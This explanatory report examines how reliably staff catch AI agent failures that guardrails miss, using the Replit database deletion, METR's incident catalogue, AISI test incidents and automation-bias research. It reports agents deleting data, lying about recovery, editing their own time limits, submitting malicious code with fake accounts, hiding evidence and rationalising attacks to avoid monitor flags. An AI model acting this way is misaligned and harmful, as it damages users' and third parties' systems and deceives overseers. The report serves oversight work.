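# How reliably staff catch AI agent misbehavior that guardrails miss

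## What guardrails leave to people

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a goal in plain language, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan over many steps, using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. Unlike a chatbot, which replies to questions, an agent acts on real files, accounts and servers. Organizations restrict their agents with guardrails, which are technical limits such as a permission rule, a sandbox or an automated check that blocks actions. Guardrails let some harmful actions through, so organizations also count on a human backstop, the people they expect to notice and stop the misbehavior that guardrails miss. Anyone who deploys agents, or judges an organization that does, has to decide how much to rely on those people.

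A small case from software work shows what guardrails leave to people. Programmers make changes in branches, which are separate versions of the code that can later be merged into the main one. Some branches exist only on one programmer's machine, while remote branches sit on a server that the whole team uses. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches." The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the ones to remove, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

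Overreach is when an agent does more than a person asked or authorized, whether or not a permission rule forbade it. A request can leave room for overreach because people who give an agent a task also give it discretion, as *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, points out. For example, "Clean up old branches" leaves open how old is old, which copies count, and whether to ask before deleting anything.

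### The main guardrails

Permission rules sort actions into those an agent may take freely, those it must ask about and those it may never take. When the agent must ask, the software shows an approval prompt, which lets a person allow or refuse one action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, most file edits, shell commands and network requests trigger a prompt in Claude Code's manual mode. A sandbox cuts the agent's tools off from the rest of the machine and from the network. It would have saved the team's branches by keeping the agent from reaching the server, but it would also have kept the agent from delivering finished work there. Sandboxes usually have this problem because useful tasks need access. Manual mode also confines the agent's writing to the folder where the user started Claude Code, but that wouldn't have protected the branches, because deleting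 a remote branch changes the server rather than the folder.

The newest of these guardrails is what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews proposed actions in place of the user. The classifier works from a set of block rules. The programmer Simon Willison has published an extract from the default list, which explicitly lists deleting remote branches, the action in the earlier example.

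### Why the rules run out

A flat ban on the command that did the damage would also block it when a programmer really does want dead branches cleared off the server. The classifier therefore weighs its block rules against what the user has authorized. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly read something the user had said as consent to it. The 17% figure may not hold, because the sample is small and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. The type of error is harder to remove, since Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

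An agent can also reach the same result in many ways. It can run the delete command directly, or write and run a short script that assembles the command. Users often give agents blanket permission to run such scripts. Auto mode suspends the blanket permissions that Anthropic knows to be dangerous, though the company concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete." Sometimes an agent can also change the limit placed on it. Passi and Singh describe the testing of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past the testers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

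Lists of rules improve, mostly after something has gone wrong or a tester has shown that it could. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several additions. One gives the classifier the state of the user's files before a command that could discard unsaved changes, and another checks whether uploaded code is going to a public or private destination. Rules also loosen. The list that Willison published blocked agents from sending code straight to a team's main branch, while Anthropic's later documentation describes routine updates of that kind as allowed. Whoever writes such a list has to balance blocking work against missing harm, and will adjust that balance as complaints and incidents come in.

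Guardrails also let some actions through on purpose. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its project without a classifier check, on the reasoning that people can review those edits afterwards. These edits can introduce a silent defect, a fault in finished work that passes the visible checks and gives no warning, without breaking any rule.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's threat model gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Any of them could have caused the branch deletions.

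An agent asked to tidy a repository might delete branches it shouldn't for four reasons. It may be overeager, meaning it understands the user's aim but takes more initiative than the user would approve. Anthropic notes that this is tricky to catch because the action resembles sensible problem-solving carried too far. The agent may also make an honest mistake about what its action could damage, for instance by treating a shared branch as its own. Another cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a file or web page. A note hidden in the project's documentation could tell the agent to delete every branch it finds. Finally, the model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal of its own. A misaligned agent might delete a branch because the code in it would have restricted the agent later.

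Anthropic wrote in that article that it did not currently see the fourth cause in practice. Later incidents make that statement harder to rely on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discloses that agents in a cybersecurity test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the episode is poor evidence about ordinary office use. Its cause is also hard to identify, because an agent that pushes an assigned task much too far can behave much like one with its own aims. Anthropic has reported other incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anyone assessing Claude's conduct in those incidents has to decide how much of it the false briefing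 explains.

The cause of an agent's misbehavior hardly matters for a guardrail, because the defense in each case is to block the action. A person looking at the screen has a harder job, because the delete command looks the same whatever its cause. Any evidence of the cause, such as a planted note or a wrong assumption about who owns a branch, is elsewhere in the agent's record.

### The five steps of a catch

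If the automated check lets the deletion through, or the user has switched the check off, a person has to do five things to catch the failure.

1. See the action. The command has to appear somewhere the person is looking, in an approval prompt, a running log or a summary.
2. Doubt it. The user asked for a cleanup and the agent is cleaning up, so nothing on the surface calls for a second look.
3. Work out what is wrong. The person has to recognize that these names refer to the shared server, and that colleagues may still need some of the branches.
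4. Stop it in time. The command takes about a second to run. Afterwards the team can recover the work only if someone still has a copy.
5. Report it, so that whoever runs the agents can change the rules and warn others.

Catching misbehavior depends on every step. The fifth, reporting, matters even when the user has already refused the command, because without a report the organization learns nothing and the same request can wipe out another team's branches the following week. Often, too, the person who notices the problem is not the person running the agent. A colleague who finds a branch missing partway through a longer cleanup can't stop the agent directly, and reporting is the only way to get the rest of the cleanup stopped.

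Each step depends on the ones before it, so decent performance at every step can still produce a poor overall result. If a person succeeds at each step 90% of the time, given success at the earlier ones, they will complete the first four about 66% of the time and all five about 59% of the time. The 90% figure is only illustrative, and real rates will vary with the task and the person. A single weak step is enough to make the overall success rate low. Someone who doubts only one in ten harmful actions can catch at most one in ten, however skilled they are at diagnosis.

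The steps also require different kinds of knowledge. AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, may help a person doubt the agent. Telling a local branch from a remote one takes skill in the work itself, which a course on AI will not teach. Stopping the command requires a control that can stop it, so Passi and Singh treat knowledge, observation and control as preconditions for meaningful intervention.

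### Who relies on the human backstop

Vendors rely on people to catch some of what guardrails miss, and they tell their customers so. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control," which Passi and Singh quote as a summary of what human oversight promises. In its security documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic makes users responsible for checking that proposed code and commands are safe before approving them, and advises organizations to train their teams in security practice.

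In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, so for many users a classifier has replaced most approval prompts. If the classifier wrongly treats "clean up old branches" as consent, nobody sees the command before it runs. The software returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Otherwise, people usually check the work at the end. Nuro, a customer that Anthropic describes, runs research agents overnight and has staff review the finished code in the morning. A team that wants a person involved earlier can choose to write a rule that requires approval before every code upload.

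Legislators also rely on people. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, but only of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These are safety components of certain regulated products, some of those products themselves, and systems for sensitive fields such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that they make up 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). An agent that tidies a code repository would not ordinarily count as high-risk.

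The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current text. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to reduce risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements," which comes close to defining a human backstop. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking it against other available evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch, because the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider but the bias arises at the deployer,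 the organization that uses the system and, under Article 26, assigns competent people to oversee it. Whether awareness reduces the bias much is an empirical question.

Article 4, on AI literacy, reaches much further. It applies to providers and deployers of AI systems generally, so it would cover a company whose programmers use a coding agent. It is also weaker than it was. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, rewrote it and postponed the high-risk rules:

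| Provision | Before the amendment | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Take measures to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level among staff | Take measures to support its development; no duty to guarantee any individual's level |
| Article 14, human oversight | High-risk systems only | Same wording; applies from December 2, 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from August 2, 2028 to regulated products |

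The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that Article 4 was changed because a strict duty burdened companies, especially smaller ones. The literacy duty already applies, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms, but the oversight duty does not yet apply. The Commission may also limit the oversight duty for regulated products where other EU product law protects people equally well. The Act therefore doesn't prove that an organization's staff can catch agent failures, because the literacy duty only requires support for learning, and the oversight duty is a design requirement that covers a minority of systems and won't apply for at least a year.

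### Context or blame

The argument for relying on people is that they know things the classifier doesn't. Only the user knows what "clean up old branches" was supposed to mean, and only a colleague may know that a branch untouched for months holds work due next week. The classifier has no access to either fact unless somebody has typed it into the session. Its designers also withhold the results that the agent's tools return, accepting some loss of context to keep planted instructions out. Anthropic, which sells the classifier, grants that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. People also seem to use their judgment when the question suits it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans and only 3% of single permission requests, though they may reject plans as often for taste as for danger.

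Passi and Singh expect agents always to need human oversight, but they object to making users the safety mechanism without giving them the authority and resources the job takes. Such users become "moral crumple zones," named after the part of a car built to absorb impact. They take the blame for failures that others shaped and that they had little means to prevent. The evidence is qualitative, from a team that tests agents on laboratory tasks, and does not show how often this happens. But it can happen through ordinary workplace decisions. For example, a company can hold its programmers responsible for whatever their agents do and also have the agents work overnight, so that a programmer who typed "clean up old branches" learns only in the morning how the agent interpreted the instruction.

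Both positions can be true of the same programmer. Which one holds in a given workplace depends on whether the person who has the missing context sees the action in time to refuse it and has the authority to do so.

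## Deciding which agent failures a person could notice

A person can refuse an agent's action only if some sign of it reaches them, so anyone relying on a human backstop should first ask where each possible failure would show. An organization can work this out before it deploys an agent. It lists what the agent has the access to do, imagines each of those things going wrong, and sorts the results into four groups:

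- Visible at once: someone runs into the result in normal work, as when a colleague opens a project and finds a branch missing.
- Visible only in logs: the record of the agent's actions shows the failure, but the finished work and the agent's summary of it do not.
- Visible only to an expert: the evidence is in view, but it takes skill in the work to see that anything is wrong.
- Disguised: the agent has made the failure look like acceptable work, for example with a false report, so that an ordinary check reassures the person who makes it.

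"At once" means that noticing the failure takes little effort, not that the person notices in time. The colleague may open the project days after the deletion. A failure's group also depends on who is looking. The user who typed "clean up old branches" might have to read a log to learn of the deletion, while the colleague finds out by accident. The list therefore needs to name a particular person or role for each failure.

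### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides evidence on how known failures fall into these groups. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an independent organization that tests AI models and analyzes incidents. It began the catalogue for a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes that assessment. METR adds new cases as it finds them, and by June 2026 the catalogue held 44 incidents. In each one an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, so the catalogue excludes honest mistakes.

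METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests of models' capabilities. Another 24 come from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards (published reports on a model's testing and behavior) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of these 24 happened during real use. Companies in the pilot assessment shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

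METR scores each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. The overreach scale measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, so it excludes cases where the agent exceeded its task without knowing it. The deception scale measures what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Both scales have four tiers, which METR defines by the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, assigns finer scores within each tier. Its overreach score reflects how much difficulty a person would have had in doing what the agent did, and its deception score reflects how difficult the deception was to detect reliably.

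Of the 44 incidents, 25 combine overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, so for that user they belong in the disguised group. But METR found no case of an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from its logs. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had applied it. For those five incidents, the agent's record was a better place to look than what the agent showed the user.

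The counts can't serve as rates. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, and included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much the company publishes. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. This weakens the reassuring finding about monitoring, because an agent that had erased its logs would be unlikely to appear in a catalogue of discovered incidents.

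### The work of reading logs

Monitoring can be a large job. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security tests in which a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the open internet, and the models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Anthropic found three such incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. The search missed one set of transcripts. Anthropic learned of a fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, after staff came across the missing set while assembling records to share with METR.

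Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. No human staff could have read that many transcripts, so "visible only in logs" often means visible to an automated scan, with people deciding what to scan and what to do about the results.

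Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covered the first three incidents, each of which affected a different organization. Anthropic said the two organizations it managed to reach had also not detected the activity before it contacted them.

Agents can produce more text than a user will read, even on a short task. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked the system which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east, and the agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer.

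### Knowledge, observation, control and intervention

A failure can be on record, in front of the right person, and still go unnoticed. Passi and Singh's framework for effective oversight helps to explain why. It has four conditions:

- Knowledge: the person has a realistic idea of what the agent can do, how it works and where it tends to fail.
- Observation: the person can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and use of tools, as well as its final output.
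- Control: the person can direct the agent, for instance by limiting its access to data or requiring confirmation for certain actions.
- Intervention: the person can step in soon enough to pause, redirect, undo or shut down the work.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, so a pause button is little help to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. Yet in the agent systems Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. They did so partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

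One case from the biology laboratory in the study shows how much knowledge can matter. Researchers gave an agent tracking data from a video of fruit flies near a small light and asked it to compare the flies' speed with the light on and with it off. The laboratory's accepted method is to average each fly's speed, then average across the group. The agent instead picked one fly with a lot of labeled data and used it to represent the group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and passed.

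The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong," and the same shortcut could have produced a wrong number with another batch of flies. Someone without their training could have read the same steps and seen only a calculation that finished without errors. The case therefore fits two groups, because finding the fault required both the log and an expert to read it. An organization that classifies such a failure only under logs might assign the review to someone without the training to spot it.

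### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, whose company SaaStr runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes what happened next. Lemkin had some warning before the deletion. Tom's Hardware quotes his complaints about "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data," but adds that he still seemed positive on balance at the end of the eighth day.

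He then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning that it should change nothing further. The university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that when he returned to the project, the agent had erased the live database. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. The failure was obvious as soon as he looked, and as the user he had every reason to care, but he couldn't stop the deletion because he wasn't watching when the agent ran it.

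When Lemkin then asked the agent what had happened, it admitted the deletion and called it a "catastrophic failure of judgment," in screenshots that SFist (2025) describes. It also told him, falsely, that he could not get the data back. The Stack observed that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore, and Replit recovered the data.

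Anyone could notice the missing data, but recognizing that the agent's statement about recovery was false took some knowledge of the product, or at least a habit of checking other sources. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's explanation of its own conduct is a poor substitute for a reliable record, and here believing the agent could have led Lemkin to lose data that he was able to restore. He also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data. If that is right, the incident could have gone worse, because the agent could have refilled the database with invented executives, and staff might not have noticed for weeks.

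Lemkin did complete the last step of a catch, reporting, when he complained publicly. Masad replied publicly that an agent in development deleting data from a live database "should never be possible." Preventing that takes a guardrail, because if Lemkin had been more alert, he would at best have found out sooner.

### The malicious code change

The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) involved more people, and they saw different parts of it. AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks and found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's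 maintainer into approving it.

The first person known to have raised the alarm was Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas who had no responsibility for the project. He was looking for software projects to help with, partly to raise his own profile (Carrier Management, 2026). He recognized the change as a trap and warned the maintainer on the project's message board. The agent replied that the change was harmless, and a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, agreed. The agent also altered the code it had submitted to hide what it had done, so anyone who looked later would have seen different evidence.

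Demir did not realize that he was arguing with an AI agent, and its replies made him doubt his conclusion. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Claude to help evaluate it. Both checks confirmed that the code was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request. AISI's summary credits the maintainer with catching the code and separately mentions a member of the public who tested it. SC Media's fuller account makes the catch look luckier, because a volunteer who happened to be there had warned the maintainer. It is not known how many other people looked at the change and saw nothing wrong.

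The institute had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, and its own staff learned of the activity from a general security alert on the morning of July 28, three days after it began. The alert flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

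The same conduct therefore belonged in two groups. The institute could see it in logs, but METR's condition is that somebody applies the monitoring, and for about three days nobody did. The maintainer had no access to those logs and faced a disguised failure backed by false witnesses. Demir saw through the disguise by running a test whose result the agent could not influence. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier," and that the margin was narrow.

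### When the log contains an excuse

Logs may also mislead the people or programs that read them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident in simulation to study how Mythos 5 and other models had reasoned. Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated, but its evidence was weak. For example, it inferred that a project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human who uses such an assistant would also have.

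This reasoning gives a monitor a justification for each step. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's judgment that, for this reason, its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior in an earlier Anthropic incident. Other records contain no reasoning about harm. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the replayed runs in which it went ahead with the attack included explicit reasoning about real-world harm. A reviewer who searches for signs of hesitation will therefore miss many of the worst runs. It is safer to check what the agent did, such as which accounts it created and whom it contacted.

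Questioning the agent is no more reliable. In one comparison, six of the seven models frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, they answered that it would harm real people. The replays are no better a guide to ordinary office use than the original test, but they show that a model's good answers about its limits are weak evidence that it will keep to them.

### Sorting the failures of one deployment

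The table below sorts one failure at a time. Its questions are ordered roughly from the hardest failures to notice to the easiest, and each failure goes in the group for the first question answered "yes". This way, a failure that fits two groups gets the more demanding check. For example, the fruit fly result goes under expert, even though a log was also needed.

One example is a coding agent with access to a team's server. If the user normally believes the agent when it says it ran the tests and they passed, a false claim counts as disguised, and someone has to rerun the tests to catch it. Noticing a silent defect in the agent's code probably takes an expert. If the agent deletes remote branches, the deletion is visible only in logs to a user who reads just the closing summary. It is visible at once to a colleague, though perhaps too late to recover the branches.

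The last column matters most because it shows whether the organization has anyone in place to notice the failure. An entry such as "the team" usually means that nobody has the job. If the named person would learn of the failure only after it caused harm, they could help with recovery but not prevent the harm.

| Question, in order | Group | What noticing takes | Write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the person checking rely mainly on the agent's own account? | Disguised | Evidence the agent can't alter, such as a separate test | Who runs the test, and when |
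| Would it take skill in the work to see the fault? | Visible only to an expert | A specialist who sees the steps as well as the result | Whose job it is, and how much time they have for it |
| Would it show only in the record of the agent's actions? | Visible only in logs | A complete record, and a person or automated scan that reads it | Who gets the alert, and how soon they can stop the agent |
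| Would someone run into the result in normal work? | Visible at once | Ordinary attention, plus a backup if the harm comes first | Who would find it, and how long after the action |
| None of these | Nobody is placed to notice | A tighter guardrail, or less access for the agent | Who decides which |

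## How people behave when they check an automated system

A person who could notice a failure may still miss it. Psychologists have studied this problem in aircraft cockpits, where computers took over much of the work of watching the engines and instruments. They divide the mistakes that come from automation bias into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a user never looks at which branches a coding agent is deleting because the agent shows no warning. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the agent asks permission to run a command and the user agrees even though the command plainly names the shared server.

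### An experiment with simulated flights

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. Their main job was to follow a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. If they didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

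Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, missed six, and for the other six gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events and make mistakes, and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
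|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 41% missed | 3% missed |
| 6 where the aid gave a wrong instruction | 65% followed it | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 89% correct | 84% correct |

The aid improved performance overall because it was usually right. But a human backstop matters only when the automation fails, and in those cases the students with the aid caught only 59% of faults when it was silent and 35% when it was wrong. The 59% overstates how many they noticed, because when the aid was silent the experimenters counted any button press as a detection, even a press of the wrong button.

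On average, these students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it really announced 94%. They relied on it anyway, so knowing in general that a system makes mistakes is not much protection. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that Skitka's team compared this behavior to social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort in a group than alone. People seem to treat the computer as another member of the group.

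### Pilots, partners and accountability

Pilots are a useful comparison to students in a laboratory, who have little at stake and no professional habits to fall back on. In trials that Aviation Today describes, pilots flew simulated trips with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway. Afterwards the same pilots said on a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A written test of procedure would therefore have been a misleading guide to what they would do.

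*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that trying to make pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable regardless of this attempt were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, so it does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely to report both the feeling and the checking. The pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared, so a reviewer's sincere statement that they checked something is rather weak evidence that they did.

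Students responded better to accountability than pilots did. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots already carry so much responsibility that an experimenter can't add to it. Given these mixed results, telling staff they will be held responsible for an agent's actions may change very little.

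Adding a second reviewer is another common remedy. Skitka tested it with 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" also worked through multiplication problems. Overall, participants missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed 54% of its wrong instructions. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but pairs did no better than people working alone. Second reviewers in ordinary workplaces also tend to have other work, so the co-pilot's multiplication problems are fairly realistic.

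In the same experiment, telling participants that they must verify everything the aid told them made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining the two types of error and how to avoid them cut commission errors, in which participants followed a wrong instruction, from 64% to 43%, but had no effect on omission errors. In a much later trial, AI-trained physicians also lost accuracy when an AI model gave them wrong advice.

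### Why people stop looking

People might follow a machine's wrong instruction because they never look at the evidence against it, or because they look and believe the machine anyway. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. Putting the evidence in front of reviewers should help if they aren't looking at it, but may do little if they see it and discount it.

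Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people favor a computer over other instruments. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students were told exactly how reliable the computer and the gauges were, then chose which engine to shut down. They mostly went with the more reliable source, and on average they showed no preference for the computer. A scenario about a car gave the same average result. In the airplane scenario, though, some students consistently favored the computer and others the gauges. Skitka concludes that the students in the flight simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges. However, participants in the written scenarios did not have to steer while they decided.

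Strong automation bias also occurs. During the Iraq War in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigations found that operators had followed the system's classification of the threat even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

People monitor automation less when it has been reliable and when other tasks compete for their attention, according to a 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. Both conditions are common at work. A better guardrail, which leaves fewer failures for people to catch, therefore also gives them more reason to stop checking. Reducing the workload would only partly help, because a 2017 review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found automation bias even among people with a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace.

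Rare failures are hard to catch even for someone who is looking. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. A recent paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, reports that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The targets were no harder to see. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain that people who rarely find a target start to demand more evidence before reporting one. In a leading account of the effect, how soon they stop searching also matters.

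Trained people also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* points out that airport screeners and radiologists show this effect, and that drivers notice fewer hazards when hazards become rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* summarizes a study in which researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

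How likely people are to miss a target depends on how rare that particular target is, as well as how rare targets are in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers of agent actions face a similar problem, because harmful actions may be uncommon overall and deleting a shared branch is only one of many kinds.

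Reading a list of commands is a different task from searching an image, so these percentages won't transfer directly. Feedback also complicates the comparison. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect appeared when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, and faded or vanished when they did not. This is probably because people come to expect nothing after a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. People who approve agent actions seldom get such prompt feedback, which might protect them a little, but they could still come to expect nothing, more slowly, after hundreds of tasks that end without trouble.

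### When people overrule the system

The evidence so far comes mostly from simulators and laboratories. One of the few good studies of real decisions is more encouraging. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scored the risk in each call from 1 to 20, based on administrative records such as a family's earlier contact with the welfare system. Call workers used the score and what the caller had told them to decide whether the county should investigate. The default for the highest-risk cases was to investigate, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one.

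Because of a technical fault, the software often read a zero where the records held something else, which made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers saw. Workers changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they weren't just ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

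Workers could overrule a wrong score without knowing that the tool was faulty. A worker who had heard a worrying account, or could see a troubling history in the records, had grounds to send an investigator whatever the score was. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, overruling the tool was feasible partly because workers had experience making these decisions without it. The study is limited as evidence for human backstops in general. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the researchers analyzed past decisions rather than assigning errors at random. Workers may also have had reasons for their decisions that were unrelated to risk, such as a recent investigation of the same family. Even so, they were professionals doing their normal job, and they did not simply defer to the tool.

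People can also overrule a system too often. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the person. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues documented it in 2015, using tasks such as predicting business students' performance based on their applications. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people become more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over its output. Algorithm aversion may lead staff to refuse a lot of harmless work for a while after a bad incident with an agent. Their high refusal rate could be mistaken for vigilance, but it doesn't measure whether they are refusing the right things.

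In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists AI predictions in some cases and, in others, contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent evidence, although the same thing in a scan can easily mislead both. Agreement between a reviewer and an agent is likewise weak evidence when both have relied on the same misleading file.

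Professional knowledge may not help a person who accepts the system's categories without question. Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and colleagues studied how doctors judge a treatment when an AI system has wrongly classified patients by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients healed at the same rate with or without the treatment. Digital Health Insights reports that the doctors failed to notice the treatment was useless, and that their results closely resembled those of lay people in an earlier study.

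### Teachers and the wrong grade

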